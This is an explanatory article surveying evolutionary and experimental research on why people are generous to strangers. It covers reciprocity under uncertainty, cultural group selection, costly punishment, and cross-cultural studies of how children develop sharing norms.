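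According to Fehr and Schmidt, fair-minded people in competition act like selfish ones unless one of the competing players can destroy part of the gains and so force a more equal result. Henrich and his co-authors agree with Binmore that the self-interest model predicts behavior well in markets where no competitor has this power. Buyers of standard goods usually lack it, because a shopper who walks away from an unfair price leaves the seller with all his other customers.

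An employer can choose among many applicants, but the person he hires decides how hard to work. In the experiments of Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger (1997), several workers competed for each job, and the one who got it then chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost her more money and benefited the firm more. A worker who cared only about her own payoff would choose the lowest effort whatever the wage, so firms should pay as little as possible. But workers who received higher wages put in more effort, and wages did not fall over time.

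## Evolutionary explanations of generosity towards strangers

Natural selection favours traits that help the people who have them survive and raise children. A tendency to give resources to unrelated strangers who will never repay them should therefore have become rarer. Yet some people in every society studied give money away in one-shot games. Either generosity to strangers benefited the giver in some way that the games leave out, or it spread for some reason other than an advantage to the individual.

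### Motives and the reasons they spread

Biologists distinguish a person's motive from the reason the motive became common. Parents usually care for their children because they love them, without thinking about passing on genes. But parental love became common because children whose parents loved them were more likely to survive. The motive is unselfish, even though it spread by helping parents leave descendants.

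One-shot games are evidence that many people do not aim to earn as much as they can, but not that generous people did worse over a lifetime than selfish ones in the conditions under which humans evolved. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) suggests that generosity spread because it brought good returns, but that it works through feelings that make people generous even when they see nothing to gain.

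One-shot generosity counts against self-interest as a description of people's motives, whichever evolutionary explanation is right. The explanations differ on whether generous people did better than their selfish neighbours, or did worse but belonged to groups that did better than others.

### Habits from a world of acquaintances

Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, accept that people cooperate with anonymous strangers, and punish them, at a cost they cannot recover. But they argue that this behaviour is not new, that it is a mistake in evolutionary terms, and that selection among individuals produced it. For most of human history, people lived in small bands and dealt mainly with people they would meet again. They may bring habits suited to that life into the laboratory, much as a taste for sugar, useful when sweet food was scarce,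 now leads people to overeat. Biologists call this a mismatch. Binmore makes a similar argument about beginners, but he expects practice to correct their habits.

Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, also doubt that explaining the game results requires a new theory of evolution. They conclude that the results show weaknesses in economists' and biologists' implicit assumptions about the mind.

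Francesco Guala's *Reciprocity* (2012) reviews replies to the mismatch argument. People distinguish between one-shot and repeated games and adjust their play. Practice does not remove unselfish behaviour either. In one experiment, costly punishment was more frequent after 50 rounds than at the start. Guala, a philosopher of economics, finds these replies powerful and adds that critics can always ask what would happen after another thousand rounds, which nobody can test.

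The first reply does not rule out the mismatch argument, which only requires that people adjust incompletely to one-shot encounters. They may give less to a partner they will meet only once and still give more than a payoff maximiser would.

### Uncertainty about meeting again

Delton and colleagues argue that incomplete adjustment may not be a mistake, because nobody can be sure that they will never meet a stranger again. A person who helps a stranger and never sees him again loses a little, but someone who cheats a stranger and then has to live beside him may lose years of cooperation.

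Suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the other person, and that people who do meet again interact five times on average. A woman meets a stranger and thinks they will probably never meet again, but there is a 16 per cent chance that she is wrong. Helping him costs her 1 now, whatever he does. If they meet again and he also starts by helping, the four later meetings are each worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her, or 8 in total. If she does not help, he stops cooperating and she gets nothing from those meetings. Suppose also that 84 per cent of people start by helping when they are going to meet the other person again. Her expected gain is then

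0.16 × 0.84 × 8 = 1.08,

which is slightly more than the cost of 1. In general, helping pays if

p × q × (n − 1) × (b − c) > c,

where p is the chance of meeting again, q the chance that the other person starts by helping if they do, n the average number of meetings, b the benefit of help and c its cost.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 individuals over 10,000 generations to see whether generosity would evolve under these conditions. The simulation paired individuals at random and randomly set each pair to interact once or repeatedly. Each individual received an unreliable clue about which it was, and those who earned more left more offspring. In the first generation, individuals who believed an interaction was one-shot almost never helped, but mutation and selection could then change how often they did.

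In the table, half of all pairs interact only once, and the benefits and costs are the same as in the example. The expected gain comes from the formula for the first generation, in which individuals help only if they think they will meet again.

| Average meetings in repeated pairs | Chance that a belief in a one-shot meeting is wrong (%) | Expected gain from helping, at a cost of 1 | How often individuals with this belief evolved to help (%) |
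|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 1.1 | 87 |
| 10 | 16 | 2.4 | 96 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.2 | 47 |

With five meetings and a 7 per cent chance of error, the expected gain would be only about 0.5, so helping would not pay.

In a second set of simulations, individuals always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before deciding that a meeting was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need very strong evidence, and as a result they helped in about 60 per cent of one-shot meetings and failed to help in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

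Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objects that cooperating is not always the best policy even when people meet again. According to the formula, with five meetings and a 16 per cent chance of meeting again, helping is worthwhile only if at least 78 per cent of strangers would start by helping too. Where fewer do, a person who learned the local custom would do better than one who helped everybody. Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that one-shot cooperation needs no such complicated explanation. They give the example of a stranger at an airport, whom you will perhaps never see again, "but why risk it?"

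The model also fits the games less closely than it fits the airport example. Simulated partners recognise each other when they meet again, whereas the receiver in an anonymous dictator game cannot repay the giver even if the two are neighbours. Giving in that game could benefit the giver only if their identity might be revealed. Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to the chance of being identified, but they did not simulate it.

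### Norms that spread through competition between groups

The main rival explanation is cultural group selection. Groups develop different social norms, and people who break them risk punishment. Groups whose norms make them more productive or better at fighting tend to replace or absorb other groups, which may also copy their norms. Henrich, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and others have developed this explanation and combine it with strong reciprocity.

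It is difficult to explain why anyone would make a sacrifice to punish free riders. Everyone in the group benefits from the punishment, but only the punishers bear the loss. People who contribute to the group but leave the punishing to others should therefore do better than the punishers and gradually replace them.

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, pointed out that this disadvantage shrinks as free riders become rare. Take an invented group of 100 people in which contributing to a joint project costs 10. Without punishment, a contributor ends up 10 behind a free rider, however many free riders there are. Suppose that some contributors also pay 1 to take 1 from each free rider. Compared with a contributor who does not punish, a punisher falls behind by

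- 20 if there are 20 free riders
- 1 if there is one
- nothing if there are none.

If 50 people punish, a free rider saves 10 by not contributing and loses 50, so free riding stays rare and punishers lose little by punishing. Selection within the group then hardly works against punishers, and even mild competition between groups can keep them common. Without punishment, selection against contributors does not weaken as they become common, which is why the 2003 article treats punishment, not generosity, as the key to the problem.

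Groups must also remain different from one another for competition between them to have an evolutionary effect. Migration soon makes neighbouring groups genetically similar, but they can stay culturally different for a long time if newcomers adopt local customs.

Punishment can keep almost any norm in place, including harmful ones, so groups could settle on very different rules. Henrich and Henrich (2006), in *Culture, evolution and the puzzle of human cooperation*, combine this cultural evolution with genetic evolution. Over many generations, people who learned local norms easily and followed them without calculation would have suffered less punishment and left more children. Their descendants would internalise norms, that is, want to follow them even when nobody could punish violations. A dictator who shares money in private would then be following an internalised norm.

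The 2003 model explains how punishment persists better than how it begins, because a lone punisher in a group of free riders bears the full cost and changes nothing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) address this problem in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In their model, people punish only if enough others are willing to, and the cost to each punisher falls as more join in. Punishers can then spread from small numbers.

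Group competition may not be necessary for cooperation to evolve, however. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated groups in which punishers did not have to punish every free rider, and free riders could start contributing to avoid further punishment. Modest punishers then gained more from the added contributions than they lost by punishing, and cooperation evolved by selection among individuals.

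An experiment gives cultural group selection some support. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished free riders in their own group more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more. This fits a psychology shaped by rivalry between groups, but a person who simply wants to win would also have more reason to punish during a contest.

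### What differences between societies can settle

If people treat strangers well because they carry over habits from dealing with acquaintances, generosity should be about the same everywhere, or greatest in small communities where people do meet again. If they instead follow norms that spread because they made cooperation among strangers possible, generosity and third-party punishment should be greatest in large societies where people often deal with strangers.

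One reason to expect more punishment in larger communities is that reputation matters less there. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) gives a second, which is that punishing someone in a close community can ruin a lasting relationship or provoke retaliation against the punisher's family.

The field results fit the second expectation better. Onlookers punished more in larger communities, dictators gave more where people bought more of their food, and the smallest communities, such as the Hadza camps, were among the least generous. Differences in the rules people follow also support it. A single inherited habit of being nice to possible future partners would not lead people to refuse offers of more than half the stake, or to accept low offers themselves while punishing dividers who make them to others.

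Supporters of the repeated-dealings explanation can reply that the same psychology would produce different behaviour in different conditions. In a market town, a stranger may be more likely to become a regular customer, and trade may bring larger gains than an exchange of garden produce. Both would raise the formula's expected return from helping. Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) reports that among the Agta, who hunt and gather in the Philippines, reciprocal sharing was more common in camps whose members changed less often.

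This reply makes the explanation compatible with the field data but much less able to predict them. If people's psychology adjusts to their society, the explanation could equally have predicted that the Hadza would be the most generous, because they are the most likely to meet their partners again. To test the reply, researchers would have to measure in advance how often strangers become partners in each society, which neither round of fieldwork did.

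The two explanations may also account for different parts of the results. Even the least generous populations in the second field round gave about a quarter of the stake in the dictator game, and a disposition that all humans share could help to explain this minimum. Norms better explain why some societies gave nearly twice as much. But hunter-gatherers have sharing norms too, so culture may also contribute to the minimum.

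### Is costly punishment mostly a laboratory behaviour?

Supporters of strong reciprocity conclude from punishment experiments that many people want to punish those who violate norms, and that individuals who punish at a loss to themselves keep people cooperating outside the laboratory. Guala argues that the experiments support only the first conclusion.

He reviewed ethnographic work on small societies and found that people often punished others but rarely suffered much for doing so. The best figures come from Polly Wiessner, who recorded 171 episodes among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Only 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, such as broken friendships or the departure of a group member, and none of those cases involved a failure to share food or do one's part. People fought in 2 per cent of the episodes, without serious injury.

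Punishing someone often takes little effort or risk when a group acts together. Among the Mbuti of central Congo, a hunter named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one of the headmen calmly invited him to leave if he thought himself too important for the group. Cephu could not hunt well with only his few families, so he apologised and gave up the meat. The others also searched his huts and took the food they found there. Punishing him left them with more food, and one of them later brought him some. Hadza who are tired of a stingy neighbour often just move camp instead of punishing him.

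Larger communities have found other ways to reduce the burden of enforcing norms. From about 1200 to 1800, villages in the Italian Alps wrote charters to protect their shared pastures. They appointed guards to catch people who broke the rules. The guards kept a third of each fine, so they earned money by enforcing the norm.

Laboratory experiments may also make punishment look more effective than it is, since most do not let the punished person retaliate. When experimenters allowed retaliation, people avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and the chance to punish no longer increased cooperation.

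In *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, Casari (2012) replies that the field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably matters outside the laboratory too. Guala accepts that people have social preferences, and that these may motivate them to set up shared systems of enforcement.

His objection is strongest against the claim that costly punishment by individuals held early human bands together. The Hadza results support it, since the Hadza may not punish as third parties. The objection matters less for the 2010 model, in which people punish as a group, and least for using the games to measure motives. Someone who pays to punish a stranger in private is not maximising her payoff, even if she would normally gossip about him instead.

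### Repeated dealings and group competition together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, asked whether either mechanism alone could produce one-shot cooperation. They simulated a game in which the first player may send any part of her money to the second, who may then send any part of his back. The experimenter doubles both transfers. Each simulated individual had an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer.

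Earlier models of repeated interaction usually allowed only a few strategies. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, for example, an individual either cooperated first and then copied the partner's last move, or never cooperated. Efferson and colleagues found that repeated interaction supported cooperation only under such restrictions. Cooperation collapsed when they also allowed "ambiguous reciprocity", in which an individual returns more than it received after a small transfer and less after a large one.

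The collapse happens in stages. First, generous individuals who answer each transfer with a larger one take over. Everybody then sends nearly the maximum, so how they would respond to a smaller transfer hardly affects their earnings. Their response rules drift at random, and some become exploitable. Ambiguous individuals exploit the people with these rules and spread. These ambiguous individuals are then displaced by people who always return less than they receive.

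Group competition alone also usually failed to produce cooperation. It succeeded only when few people moved between groups, richer groups nearly always won contests, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest.

In the simulations, repeated dealings and competition between groups together produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, under a wide range of conditions. Repeated dealings make cooperation possible within a group, and competition removes groups in which cooperation has started to collapse. The groups did not have to be very different, as differences between them accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies.

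In the model combining both mechanisms, individuals evolved to open generously and return more than they received within their own group, but to open low and return less with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction with 143 members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who played the game once with a partner from their own or the other group. They behaved as predicted. Second players tended to raise the level of cooperation with insiders and lower it with outsiders, which is more informative than favouritism towards one's own group, because many theories predict favouritism. This is one experiment in one region, and people there may have learned to treat outsiders this way from local norms.

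### When children begin to differ

Comparing children across societies is another way to test the explanations. If generosity to strangers comes mainly from an inherited habit, children should show it in a similar form everywhere, and differences between societies should remain small as the children grow up. If it depends on norms, young children should behave alike across societies, then diverge as they learn what the adults around them expect.

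House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, including the Hadza, the Shuar and city dwellers in Germany, India and the United States. In a simplified dictator game, each person could keep two rewards or give one of them to an absent stranger. About 54 per cent of the American adults chose to share, compared with 20 per cent of the Shuar and the Hadza.

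Children's choices began to resemble those of adults in their own society at about the age of eight, and the resemblance became reliable at about ten. Adults were more likely to share if others in their society thought that sharing was the correct choice, even after the researchers accounted for each adult's own opinion. That result covers only seven societies, and the adults gave their opinions after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

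The researchers also tested how children react to norms. Before choosing, each child watched a video in which a local adult said that sharing was right, that keeping both rewards was right, or that either was fine. Compared with the neutral message, the generous one raised the odds that a child would share about fourfold, and the selfish one cut them by almost two-thirds. These reactions developed similarly in the six societies where the researchers showed all three videos. Children may simply do what an adult seems to want, and House and colleagues suspect this is why even the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix followed the message.

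Punishment develops at about the same time. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, a study of 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, found that children began to punish selfish choices on a stranger's behalf in middle childhood, at a similar pace in each society. At that age, norms also began to affect whether children punished in some of the societies. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) reports that children in some places already seemed sure that punishing generosity was wrong but were less certain about punishing selfishness. A message about punishing selfishness could therefore influence them more.

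Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) extended this work beyond sharing to fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. They studied 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru and Uganda, and among the Shuar. They also asked more than 160 other children and nearly 90 adults what people ought to do. According to Boston College, where part of the team works, younger children tended to be self-interested in all five societies, and older children's behaviour began to reflect local norms.

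An inherited habit of generosity alone can't easily explain why generosity towards strangers appears so late in childhood and differs so much between societies. This pattern supports the claim that people learn how generous to be from those around them, although children of eight to ten are also learning to control impulses and to see things from other people's point of view.

The ability to learn norms could help keep groups different, as cultural group selection requires. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, a 2025 experiment, found that by middle childhood children quickly work out the norms of a new social setting and follow them only there. A child who moved to another group would therefore probably adopt its customs.

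The studies of children cannot show how the ability to learn norms evolved. Competition between groups may have favoured people who learned norms readily, but so may life in a small community, where a newcomer who ignores the local rules soon runs out of partners. Zefferman argues that uncertainty about meeting again can explain why people learn norms, but not why they cooperate in one-shot encounters.
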